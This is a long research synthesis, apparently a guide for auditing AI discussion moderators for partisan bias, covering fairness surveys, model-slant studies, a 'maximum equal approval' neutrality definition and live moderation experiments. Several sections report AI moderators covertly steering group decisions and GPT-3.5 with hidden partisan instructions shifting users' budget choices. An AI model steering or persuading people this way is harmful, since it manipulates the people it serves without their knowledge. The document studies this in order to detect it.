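| AI | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Human | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

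People on the right rate the AI moderator 0.6 points lower for fairness than people on the left do, but they also rate the human moderator 0.5 points lower. Only the remaining 0.1 points are specific to the AI. Without the human comparison, an auditor might have attributed the whole gap to the AI.

This subtraction doesn't prove that the remaining 0.5 is mere suspicion. The human moderators may have been unfair to the right, and the AI may have been unfair in the same way. It also doesn't show whether the extra 0.1 comes from what the AI did or from people knowing that it was an AI. One way to find out is to not tell participants which kind of moderator they have. Mohammadi and Yasseri told theirs that the feedback they received could come from a human expert or an AI.

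How a moderator introduces itself can also affect its fairness ratings. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of public opinion in Germany and the United States, hypothesizes that Republicans will oppose AI moderation that aims to reduce bias but may accept moderation in the name of safety. If that is right, a moderator that says it is there to "reduce bias" could get lower ratings from the right before the discussion starts. The human and AI moderators should therefore use the same introduction.

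A difference of 0.1 is also very hard to measure. Suppose 50 people on each side rate each kind of moderator, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the difference between the gaps is 1.5 × √(4/50), or about 0.42, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 0.9. Reducing the margin of error to 0.1 would take almost 14,000 participants, and more if members of a group influence one another's ratings. Most studies of live discussions can detect only large gaps.

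### How Americans rate the slant of AI answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall surveyed Americans about perceived slant in AI answers. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Participants compared pairs of anonymised answers, so they couldn't react to a company's name, and someone who distrusts all AI had no reason to mark down one answer more than the other.

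Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on the direction of the slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both groups saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in all eight companies' models, while Democrats saw it in seven companies' models and thought it was weaker. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, which users on average couldn't distinguish from neutral.

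The hostile media effect can't explain why Democrats saw a slant towards their own side, because it predicts that they would see one against it. It may explain part of the extra slant that Republicans saw. The survey is therefore better evidence for the slant both parties saw than for the extra slant only Republicans saw. An auditor can read a moderator survey the same way. If opponents of the identification requirement also think the moderator favoured them, the supporters' complaint becomes much more credible.

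The researchers also tested a simple instruction telling the models to be neutral. Without it, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer in favor of abolishing the death penalty, which users rated as left-leaning. With it, a Google model's answer on the same question included strong arguments from both sides and mentioned that states remain divided. Neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance" and "complex". The instruction made answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and users said they were more likely to trust them.

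An operator could easily add the same instruction to a moderator's system prompt, but the moderator might then sound more balanced without treating the two sides more evenly. If it called voter identification "complex" and then gave three arguments for one side and one for the other, its ratings might improve more than its conduct. The operator should therefore repeat both the survey and the paired-prompt audit with the new instruction in place.

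In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the survey, with models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw the most left-wing slant, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five main models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted, above those that leaned towards their own party. This suggests people don't just want an AI that agrees with them, though they may also call an answer unslanted because they like it. Hall adds that language models' ratings of political slant often differ from Americans' ratings, so an LLM judge is not yet a substitute for asking both sides.

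### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define the neutral response to a contested question as the one with maximum equal approval. People's ratings are therefore part of the definition of neutrality, whereas most surveys treat them as evidence about a model's neutrality.

Equal approval alone would be a poor goal. Suppose a moderator refuses to summarise the voter-identification debate, and supporters and opponents both give the refusal an approval score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap between them is zero. If a summary with both sides' arguments would score 0.68 with supporters and 0.70 with opponents, it would serve both sides better, despite its gap of 0.02.

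The definition therefore has two steps. Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the two sides' approval of a response *y*. First, discard every response for which some alternative has higher approval on one side and at least as high approval on the other. The responses that remain form the Pareto frontier, *P*. Then choose the one with the smallest gap:

*y*\* = the response *y* in *P* that minimises |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

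Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. If the frontier is continuous and includes responses that favour each side, it must cross the line of equal approval exactly once. A limited set of real responses may have none at that point, so the researchers pick the response on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. They got similar results on their data when they compared the two scores by ratio instead, or when they picked the response with the highest approval from its less approving side.

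The order of the steps matters for the Community Notes that Li and Bakker compared. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters both preferred the AI notes, so the first step eliminates the human notes. If those were the only two options, maximum equal approval would select the AI notes despite their wider gap.

The rule can also make approval more equal mainly by lowering one side's score. Suppose one summary scores 0.68 with supporters and 0.70 with opponents, and another scores 0.67 and 0.80. Both are on the frontier, and the rule chooses the first, which scores 0.01 higher with supporters but 0.10 lower with opponents. People can disagree about whether that is fair, and the approval scores can't settle it.

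### Testing the definition on twenty issues

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans are divided over values, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, with wording that ranged from strongly in favour to strongly against. Each question got eight responses, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of different models, with little more instruction than a word limit. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and concluded by acknowledging the trade-offs.

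The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four issues, then read one response on each issue without knowing which model had written it. They rated seven statements per response, giving 208,152 ratings in total. Five of the statements were about the response, including "I approve of this AI response", "This AI response is fair" and "This AI response is biased against my view". The other two were about whether participants trusted the AI and would use it again. Ratings of all seven were correlated, so the researchers used approval for their main results. The table shows approval averaged over the 20 issues.

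| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Share of issues where it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 15% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0% |
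| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 60% |

Liberals liked the default answers of every model except Grok more than conservatives did. Grok's average gap was as small as that of the balanced responses, but both sides liked its answers less than the balanced ones. Its answers reached the Pareto frontier on only 1 of the 20 issues, compared with 17 for the balanced responses. Grok's average gap also combines opposite leans that cancel out, since liberals liked its answers more on abortion and conservatives liked them more on deportation. An auditor should therefore report both the net gap and the average size of the gap regardless of direction.

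Grok's general political lean is unclear. Americans in Hall's late-summer 2025 survey rated it the most left-leaning model, Grok 4.1 showed almost no overall lean here, and Grok 4.3 leaned right in the NewsBench test of answers about the news. The versions and measures differ, so an operator can't rely on a result for an earlier version or a different task.

On average, each side's approval of balanced responses was less than 10 percent lower than its approval of responses that argued for its own position, a surprisingly small drop. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

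This is strong evidence that opposing sides can approve of the same answer, at least when they read it alone. It is weaker evidence about individual answers, because each of the 1,600 got only about 19 ratings. Pooling the ten questions on an issue gives about 93 ratings per side for each kind of response. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, a gap on one issue has a margin of error of about ±0.09, so some of the closest contests were probably decided by chance. The averages over all 20 issues are much more precise. The balanced responses also had an advantage over the default ones, because GPT-5.4 had exact instructions for presenting both sides.

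Approval, especially of default answers, also fell when the user's question was emotionally or politically charged, so pleasing both sides of a heated discussion may be harder for a moderator than these averages suggest.

### Sides by issue, and values without facts

The researchers defined sides by people's positions on each issue rather than by party. Most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative one on others. Views on labour unions and the death penalty followed the divide between liberals and conservatives only loosely. Sorting people by party could therefore distort the gap between the two sides' ratings. If Carol is a Democrat who supports the requirement and felt the moderator had slighted its supporters, sorting by party would count her as an opponent, and her low rating would pull down the opponents' average instead of the supporters'.

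Sorting by issue still requires the auditor to choose the question that divides people. If the question is "Should the state require photo identification?", someone who would accept a requirement if the cards were free is put on the same side as someone who wants one regardless. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that an issue can have more than two sides and suggest finding them by grouping people with similar opinions.

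The researchers left out purely factual disputes because their definition is for conflicts over values, which facts can't settle. Approval doesn't show that an answer is true, and a vague answer could win more equal approval than an accurate one. The researchers expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Until someone does, maximum equal approval is a reasonable test for a moderator's summary of a debate over whether to require identification, but a risky one for its corrections, where the rival standards of neutrality also give different results.

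### When people notice bias and are swayed anyway

People may rate a moderator highly even when it has tried to influence them. The Yale students whose moderators pushed them in opposite directions raised no objections, and people can feel included in a discussion even when they have had little part in it. A moderator may also have influenced people who gave it low ratings. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked more directly whether noticing bias protects people from it in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*.

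In one experiment, 299 American Democrats and Republicans talked to GPT-3.5, which had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

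Only 54 percent of the people who talked to a biased version recognised that it was biased, and the share was the same in both parties. Those who noticed seemed to shift their views as much as those who didn't. That comparison is weak because only about 100 people noticed, too few to detect a modest protective effect, and they answered the question about bias after the model had influenced them. Some may also suspect any AI of bias. The main finding, that a biased AI can move people towards a position their own party usually opposes, is firmer because the researchers assigned the versions at random. However, the model they tested, GPT-3.5, is now very old.

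A later experiment gives a better test because it varied people's suspicions at random. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

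Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). The share of people who completely abandoned the view was 34.4 percent without a warning and 22.1 percent after the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more. The warning's effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, but even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

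The two experiments are fairly consistent. Suspicion weakened the AI's influence in the second but left most of it intact, and the first had too few participants to detect a 28 percent reduction. A gap in perceived fairness can therefore create a real asymmetry even when the moderator treats everyone alike. If only supporters of the identification requirement think the moderator is against them, the same correction will probably change fewer minds among them than among opponents.

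### Ratings from people the moderator has corrected

The participants in the study of maximum equal approval rated answers to a stranger's question, whereas Ann has to rate a moderator that has just told five other people she was wrong. She may give it a lower rating for that alone, and if her side made more false claims, more of her allies will have been corrected in the same way.

Suppose people the moderator corrected rate its fairness 4.6 on average and everyone else rates it 5.6, whichever side they are on. If the moderator corrected 20 of the 50 people on the right and 5 of the 50 on the left, the right's average is (20 × 4.6 + 30 × 5.6) / 50 = 5.2 and the left's is 5.5. The gap of 0.3 arises entirely because the moderator corrected more people on the right.

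An auditor could remove this gap by comparing corrected people only with other corrected people, and uncorrected people only with other uncorrected people. But if the moderator had corrected the right unfairly, that comparison would also hide the effect of the unfairness. The auditor should report the gap with and without this adjustment, and have independent readers judge which corrections were justified. If people on the right still give lower ratings than people on the left after equally justified corrections, the number of corrections can't be the reason. The reason might be the tone of the corrections, the hostile media effect, or a stronger prior distrust of AI.

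The auditor can also show the transcript to people from both sides who took no part in the discussion. They haven't been embarrassed by a public correction, so comparing their ratings with the participants' gives some idea of how much that embarrassment affects the ratings. These readers can still see hostility towards their side where there is none, and they know less about what it was like to take part. If the readers and the participants both report that the moderator spoke more harshly to Ann than to Dan, the auditor has a specific claim to check against the transcript.

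## What experiments with live AI moderators have measured

To check whether an AI moderator speaks more harshly to one political side, an auditor needs to know each participant's side, what the moderator did to each participant, and how fair both sides thought it was. Researchers have run several experiments in which an AI moderated live group discussions, with thousands of participants in total. These experiments mostly tested whether AI helps groups agree or consider more arguments, and none of the results described here compare interventions or fairness ratings between political sides. But one experiment shows how an auditor could detect steering, and an auditor could still use some of the logs to check whether the moderator treated the sides differently.

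### Steering a group's money

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, recruited 879 people online and had them decide, in groups of three, how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group held three rounds, with three charities in each. Members privately wrote down how they would split the money, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately wrote down a final split. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the payout.

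In the first study, with 204 people, every round had an AI moderator. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini the same short instructions and compared them. In the second, with 675 people, they used only Gemini and compared two moderation strategies with having no moderator. In one, Gemini summarised the discussion. In the other, it stepped in only when it noticed specific problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons or one member staying silent.

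Neither strategy significantly increased agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, discussion raised agreement by 28.9 points without a moderator, 31.8 with the summarising moderator and 26.4 with the problem-spotting moderator. There wasn't much room for improvement, since at least half of the unmoderated discussions ended in complete agreement.

The moderators seemed to change where the money went. The share going to the Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led human rights organisations, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting moderator than with no moderator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising moderator. In the first study, groups moderated by Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than unmoderated groups did, but all the unmoderated groups were in the second study.

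The AI moderators had no instruction to favour anything, unlike the human moderators at Yale, who read out scripted endorsements. The summarising moderator was even told not to suggest splits or take sides. After reading transcripts, the researchers suspect that the moderators steered groups by repeating members' proposals. When a moderator restated one member's unusual split in a tidy summary, it may have started to look like a natural option for the whole group. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the larger shift came from the moderator whose main job wasn't summarising.

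A moderator's instructions could also bias it. One sample message for the summarising moderator includes the words "everyone wants to help people over planet", although several of the charities in the task were environmental. The designers presumably included the message only to show the right tone, and it can't explain a loss to a women's charity. But an auditor should check a political moderator's sample messages for similar unintended bias.

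The steering result is exploratory, because the researchers designed the study to test agreement. Nine charities and two strategies gave 18 comparisons, and chance alone would put about one of them below p = 0.05. The reported p-value, under 0.001, remains significant after correction for the 18 comparisons, although the largest of 18 estimates probably overstates the true effect. Clustering is a more serious worry. Each group discussed each charity once, so each comparison rests on about 75 groups with the moderator and 75 without, and members of a group often settled on the same split. If the test counted three identical splits as independent, a p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.06.

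Participants preferred having a moderator and mentioned inclusion 196 times when explaining why. But participation was no more equal with one. The variance in the number of messages per member was 2.22 without a moderator, 2.39 with the summarising moderator and 2.14 with the problem-spotting moderator, even though the problem-spotting moderator invited quiet members to speak 251 times. The moderators also wrote a lot. In the first study, Gemini wrote 539 of the 655 words in an average discussion.

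Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but participants in their survey did not report feeling more heard with a moderator. Right after each round, their average rating of how far they had felt heard was 4.5 out of 5 without a moderator and 4.4 with either strategy. Participants expressed a feeling of inclusion only when explaining their preference. The paper also reports that people trusted the process more when the moderator was steering, but none of the survey questions it lists is about trust.

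### Adapting the design to political sides

The same design could detect partisan steering if the options were political. Participants in the voter-identification chat could divide an election budget among fraud investigations, free identification cards and extra polling stations. The researchers would record everyone's side and preferred split beforehand, then give some groups an AI moderator at random. For each item in the budget:

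steering = average change with the moderator − average change without it

If the share for fraud investigations fell by 2 points in unmoderated groups and by 7.5 in moderated ones, the moderator would have lowered it by 5.5 points. Parisi and colleagues compared only the final splits, so part of the gap they found could reflect chance differences in what people wanted at the start. Measuring changes would largely remove that problem and would also show who changed their position. The shift might come entirely from Ann, Bill and Carol, or from opponents who had been willing to fund some investigations until the moderator summarised the case against doing so.

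The charity experiment had random assignment and real stakes, but the researchers didn't record anyone's politics, and the charities weren't opponents in a dispute. The loss to a women's rights charity doesn't establish a conservative lean, because nobody knows whether the charity's supporters in this sample were on the left, or whether the moderator treated them any differently. Agreement was also unusually easy to reach. A moderator that repeats outlying proposals might have much more influence, or much less, in a group whose members have argued about the subject for years.

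Even a clear partisan shift wouldn't prove that the moderator was unfair. An unmoderated discussion is a useful baseline but not a neutral one, because the most talkative member may dominate it. In Córdova and colleagues' hiring task, groups with an AI moderator posted almost 60 percent more messages agreeing on a candidate, which looks like an improvement because the researchers knew which candidate was best. An election budget has no known best answer. A second comparison, with trained human moderators or with an AI moderator that people from both sides helped design, would give a better idea of whether the shift was a problem.

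### Automated moderation in Deliberative Polls

In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the video platform that Stanford built to run these discussions without a human moderator. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. The software manages the speaking queue and the agenda, and prompts people who have been quiet. Most of this doesn't require a language model, but the platform also analyses the conversation as it happens and can suggest arguments that the group has barely discussed.

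The platform sends these suggestions privately, as part of a prompt to speak. This spares shy people embarrassment, but it also makes a partisan lean harder for participants to notice. If Frank suddenly mentions the cost of getting a birth certificate, the others will assume the point was his own. If the platform suggested the same argument to Carol, who supports the requirement, she might end up making her opponents' case. An auditor would therefore need to compare how often the platform prompts each side and which side's arguments it suggests.

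*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that participants in a 2023 study rated the platform's discussions about as highly as those with human moderators, including on whether "opposing arguments were considered". That question is close to one about fairness, so splitting the answers by political side would give a rough perceived-fairness gap.

Opinion changes by party are available for at least one American poll on the platform, in which 962 people discussed climate and energy policy in September 2021. Nearly all the changes were towards doing more about climate change, generally among Republicans as well as Democrats, though Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. The results can't show whether the moderator steered participants, because the comparison group only filled in the surveys. The briefing materials, the experts or the other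 participants could also have caused the changes.

A Finnish experiment comes closer to isolating the moderator's effect. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes how 671 people discussed drug policy and fuel taxation in groups of about ten. The researchers randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform with automated moderation. Everyone had the same briefing materials and the same chance to question experts. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions.

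This is somewhat reassuring, because strong steering by the software should have produced a different shift from the one with human moderators. But the comparison would not reveal a lean that the software and the human moderators shared. Similar average shifts could also hide a difference between sides, for example if the platform moved opponents of drug liberalisation more and supporters less. The experiment was small for detecting such a difference. If the three conditions were equal in size and each side made up half the sample, a comparison of the two sides' shifts between two conditions would have a margin of error of about 0.37 standard deviations, even ignoring clustering.

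Neither the Finnish abstract nor Gelauff and colleagues' account reports evaluations of the moderator by party. Finland has many parties, so dividing participants by their position on each issue would make more sense there. The researchers surveyed opinions three times before the discussions, so they already have the data to do this.

### A bot that adds missing arguments

ArgumentBot, which adds arguments to online discussions, has had a larger test than most AI moderators. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* reports two experiments in Britain, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the discussion with a list of arguments based on a survey of 66 experts, and posted one that nobody had mentioned.

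In the first experiment, participants in groups with the bot made an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the averages were 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator, 16.6 when it appeared as an AI moderator and 15.4 without it. Participation was no more balanced with the bot than without it. In the second experiment, people in groups with either kind of moderator also rated the discussion about 0.19 standard deviations less representative of different views, despite hearing more arguments. The researchers suggest that the bot's additions may have felt like intrusions, or that people with unusual views saw it add only mainstream arguments.

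Partisanship may also explain this, since people may resent a bot that mostly fills gaps in the other side's arguments. The researchers recorded participants' positions and political ideology beforehand but didn't compare the sides in their main results.

Suppose the voter-identification chat has a list of ten arguments for the requirement and ten against. Supporters have made eight of theirs and opponents two. The bot will add four arguments, and it could choose them in at least three ways that someone could call even-handed.

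| Rule for the four additions | Supporters' arguments aired | Opponents' arguments aired |
|---|---|---|
| Two for each side | 10 | 4 |
| Pick at random from the missing arguments | 8.8 on average | 5.2 on average |
| Help whichever side has had fewer aired | 8 | 6 |

The first rule treats the sides equally but doesn't narrow the gap. The third does the most to narrow it, but every addition goes to the opponents, and Bill could reasonably ask why the moderator is arguing with him. ArgumentBot uses the second rule. An auditor can use mirrored transcripts to test whether a bot applies its rule equally to both sides, whichever rule it uses.

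A bot can pass that test and still favour a side through its list of arguments. ArgumentBot's list has separate entries for "diagnosis speed" and "timeliness of diagnosis", which are nearly the same point. Splitting an argument in two doubles its chance of selection. If the list for the voter-identification chat had twelve arguments for the requirement and eight against, and each side had made four of its arguments, two-thirds of the missing ones would support the requirement. People from both sides should therefore agree on the list beforehand, including which arguments count as distinct.

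It also matters why a side has said less. If Dan, Eve and Frank are shy, adding their arguments helps them, but if only one person opposes the requirement, equal coverage gives that person's views far more weight than their share of the group. Equal coverage may be right for a discussion meant to inform people, but it is harder to defend just before a binding vote.

### Seeking common ground or adding dissent

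In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared an AI moderator that looks for agreement with one that adds missing views. The study is about reducing polarisation, but it did not bring together people from opposing parties. The researchers randomly assigned 16 master's students in the Netherlands to four groups, which discussed compulsory home energy improvements and offshore wind power. Every three minutes, one version summarised common ground and suggested a compromise. The other used a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people to create an imagined person whose views the group had overlooked, and argued from that person's perspective.

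Fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned when the AI added missing views than when it sought common ground. The study had only 16 people and no unmoderated groups, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds up, a moderator that seeks common ground will tend to strengthen whichever side starts with a majority. In a group with five supporters and one opponent of a requirement, seeking common ground could do more to move people towards the requirement than arguing for missing views would, even though it sounds more neutral.

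The Stanford researchers who tested AI-guided rounds in *Beyond Moderation* also used a moderator that builds on agreement. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the effects were strongest among people with the most extreme initial views. This could be good news for divided groups, but "extreme" combines both ends of the scale. If strong supporters of a policy moved a long way and strong opponents hardly moved, the combined result would look the same as if both had moved moderately. The abstract doesn't report the two ends separately. (A related Stanford project, *Beyond argumentation*, moderated extreme views on voter identification and other issues, but there the AI guided people individually.)

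### A moderator that learned from earlier groups

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to train a general-purpose moderator. They first had 432 people, in groups of three, discuss a policy, negotiate over money and choose a charity. An AI moderator followed hand-written instructions for each task. A language model then generated 53 rules from the transcripts and the participants' feedback, and 462 new people did the same tasks with a moderator that followed those rules.

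Some participants complained of uneven attention when the moderator used the hand-written instructions. One thought it should have "targeted all participants for follow up instead of just one or two". With the learned rules, the moderator spoke 25 percent less often, and participants' ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. Part of that improvement may come from differences between the people, because the researchers tested the two versions on separate samples at different times. The complaints are not evidence of a partisan asymmetry, since a moderator may concentrate on one or two people because they are quiet, and nobody checked which position those people held.

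The policy discussions covered two political proposals. Half the groups discussed whether police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public, and the other half whether some Medicaid recipients should have to work, volunteer or study to keep their health coverage. With both versions of the moderator, people moved towards the proposal they discussed, by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The researchers consider this shift slight, and it can't be attributed to the moderator because every group had one. Each proposal had only one wording, so some people may simply have become more willing to agree with any proposal. Giving half the groups the opposite proposal would have tested this.

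The learned rules are public, and several could affect sides unequally, although the three described here don't mention politics. One is to adopt the group's vocabulary. That builds rapport among friends, but if most of the group says "election integrity", the moderator will start using one side's term. Another is not to bring back rejected options once a group has agreed quickly and enthusiastically, which favors the majority. Under a third, when one participant's demands are blocking an agreement, the moderator should remind the group what it will lose by failing to agree. In a group of two supporters and one opponent, most of that pressure would fall on the opponent.

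Those rules came from tasks in which participants were usually rewarded for agreeing, and they may work well there. For a political discussion, an operator should at least test them with each side in the minority. If the moderator puts equal pressure on a lone supporter and a lone opponent, it is favouring majorities rather than one political side. Over many groups, though, the side with more members would still benefit.

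### What the studies recorded

The table covers the experiments with groups of three or more people. Most of the researchers asked participants about their views beforehand, and several asked something close to a fairness question.

| Study | Views recorded beforehand | Closest question to fairness | Interventions or ratings compared by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues | Preferred split of the money | Whether people felt heard | No |
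| Stanford's platform (Gelauff and colleagues) | Policy opinions, and party in the 2021 climate poll | Whether the group considered opposing arguments | Not reported |
| Lindell and colleagues | Policy opinions | None in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
| *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* | Position and ideology | Whether everyone had an equal chance to contribute | Not in the main results |
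| Xia and colleagues | Position on each policy | Perceived equality and respect | Not reported |
| *Beyond Moderation* | Initial views | Preference for the conversation | Not in the abstract |
| Liu and colleagues | Position on the proposal, but not party | Whether people felt heard | Not reported |
| Córdova and colleagues | None, as the task had no political sides | Usefulness of the moderator | Not applicable |

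*Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Duke Today interview with the sociologist Christopher Bail, describes an experiment that paired people who disagreed about gun control. A chatbot reworded messages between them to make them more constructive for the recipient. The rewording improved how people rated the conversations but didn't change their views on policy. An auditor could use the same design to test whether the chatbot softens one side's messages more than the other's, and whether people on each side think the new wording preserves their meaning.

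### Logs that could be reanalysed

Liu and colleagues' logs are probably the most useful for studying partisan asymmetry. Each time a participant posted, the moderator decided whether to speak, and the platform recorded the decision with the reasons and rules behind it. An auditor can therefore count how many chances the moderator had to intervene, which can't be learned from most logs. Liu and colleagues describe the data as released. If the 298 policy discussions were typical of the three tasks, they would contain roughly a thousand interventions.

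The auditor would sort participants by the position they held on the proposal before the discussion. Two readers who can't see those positions would label each intervention as an invitation, a challenge, a summary or something else, and note whom it addressed. The auditor could compare how often the moderator challenged each side per opportunity, using the group as the unit of analysis and adjusting for which side was in the minority. Since the paper also includes the moderator's instructions, the auditor could run mirrored versions of the transcripts through the same model.

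ArgumentBot offers something close to a natural experiment. The researchers instructed its language model to pick a missing argument at random, so whether an addition favoured or opposed AI in healthcare should depend only on chance and on which arguments were missing. An auditor could take groups missing similar arguments and compare the ratings of people whose side the bot helped with those of people whose side it didn't. This would show whether people rate a moderator as less fair when it argues against them. The researchers have deposited the data in a public archive, for release when the paper appears in a journal.

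The auditor should first check that the choices were random, because language models often pick some options more than others when asked to choose at random. The two experiments produced nearly 2,000 additions, so if half of the missing arguments favoured AI in healthcare, the bot's share of favourable additions should be within about 2 percentage points of half. A larger gap would mean that the model had favoured one side while apparently following a neutral rule.

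Stanford's platform has the most data from actual political discussions. Its logs identify each speaker and record the queue, the prompts and what happened after them. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants. An auditor could combine the logs with the surveys to check whether equally quiet people on each side were equally likely to get a prompt, and whether the suggested arguments tended to support or contradict the recipient's view. The software changed over the years, so the auditor would have to analyse each version separately.

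Parisi and colleagues' transcripts could help explain the steering they found, even without data on anyone's politics. Researchers could classify people who initially gave the Global Fund for Women more than a third of the money as its supporters and those who gave it less as its opponents. If the moderator restated opponents' proposals more often than supporters', relative to how many each group made, repetition would be a much more convincing explanation for the charity's loss.

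## Whether AI-written summaries and group statements represent both sides

If a moderator restates one side's proposals too often, it influences the people in the discussion. A statement it writes for the group can also influence people who weren't there, such as legislators who read only that statement. If the voter-identification group's statement explains why Ann worries about fraud but adds only that "others disagreed", those readers won't learn why Dan, Eve and Frank oppose the requirement.

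### Measuring what a text includes

The most direct measure is the share of each side's points that a summary keeps. Suppose supporters of the requirement made ten distinct points and opponents made five. A statement with four points from each side gives them equal space, but it keeps 40 percent of the supporters' points and 80 percent of the opponents'. A statement with four points from supporters and two from opponents keeps 40 percent of each side's points, but gives supporters twice the space. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, score news summaries by two similar standards, one based on equal space and the other on how closely a summary matches the political mix of its sources. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) also accounts for repetition, since one sentence about fraud can cover eight messages about it.

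A summary can include a point but misstate it, and the people who made the point are the best judges of whether that has happened. Automated scores can be badly misleading. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) gives a made-up example in which three people argue about spending money on doughnuts. A summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.62.

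An auditor can also measure how similar a summary or group statement is to each side's opinions. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This works for thousands of opinions, but a statement that mentions one side's worries only to dismiss them might still score as similar to that side's opinions.

Finally, the auditor can ask participants how strongly they endorse the statement and compare the two sides' averages, as Stray and colleagues did with approval. Like approval, endorsement doesn't prove accuracy, since people may endorse a statement just because they think it came from a fair process.

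### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that a divided group might endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and sent it to the system. Participants never spoke to each other directly.

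A language model turns the participants' written opinions into 16 draft statements. A second model uses each participant's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts two at a time. If one draft would beat every other draft head to head, it wins. The system repeats this process to produce several winners. Participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks one. They then write critiques of it, which the system uses to draft new statements for another vote.

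A side can lose out at any of these stages. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, which shares several authors with the original study, points out that participants may find none of the drafts representative, or that the second model may predict some people's preferences less accurately, for example if they write in non-standard English. Their simulated votes would then support drafts they don't like. An auditor can compare the accuracy of these predictions between sides, because participants also rank some of the statements themselves.

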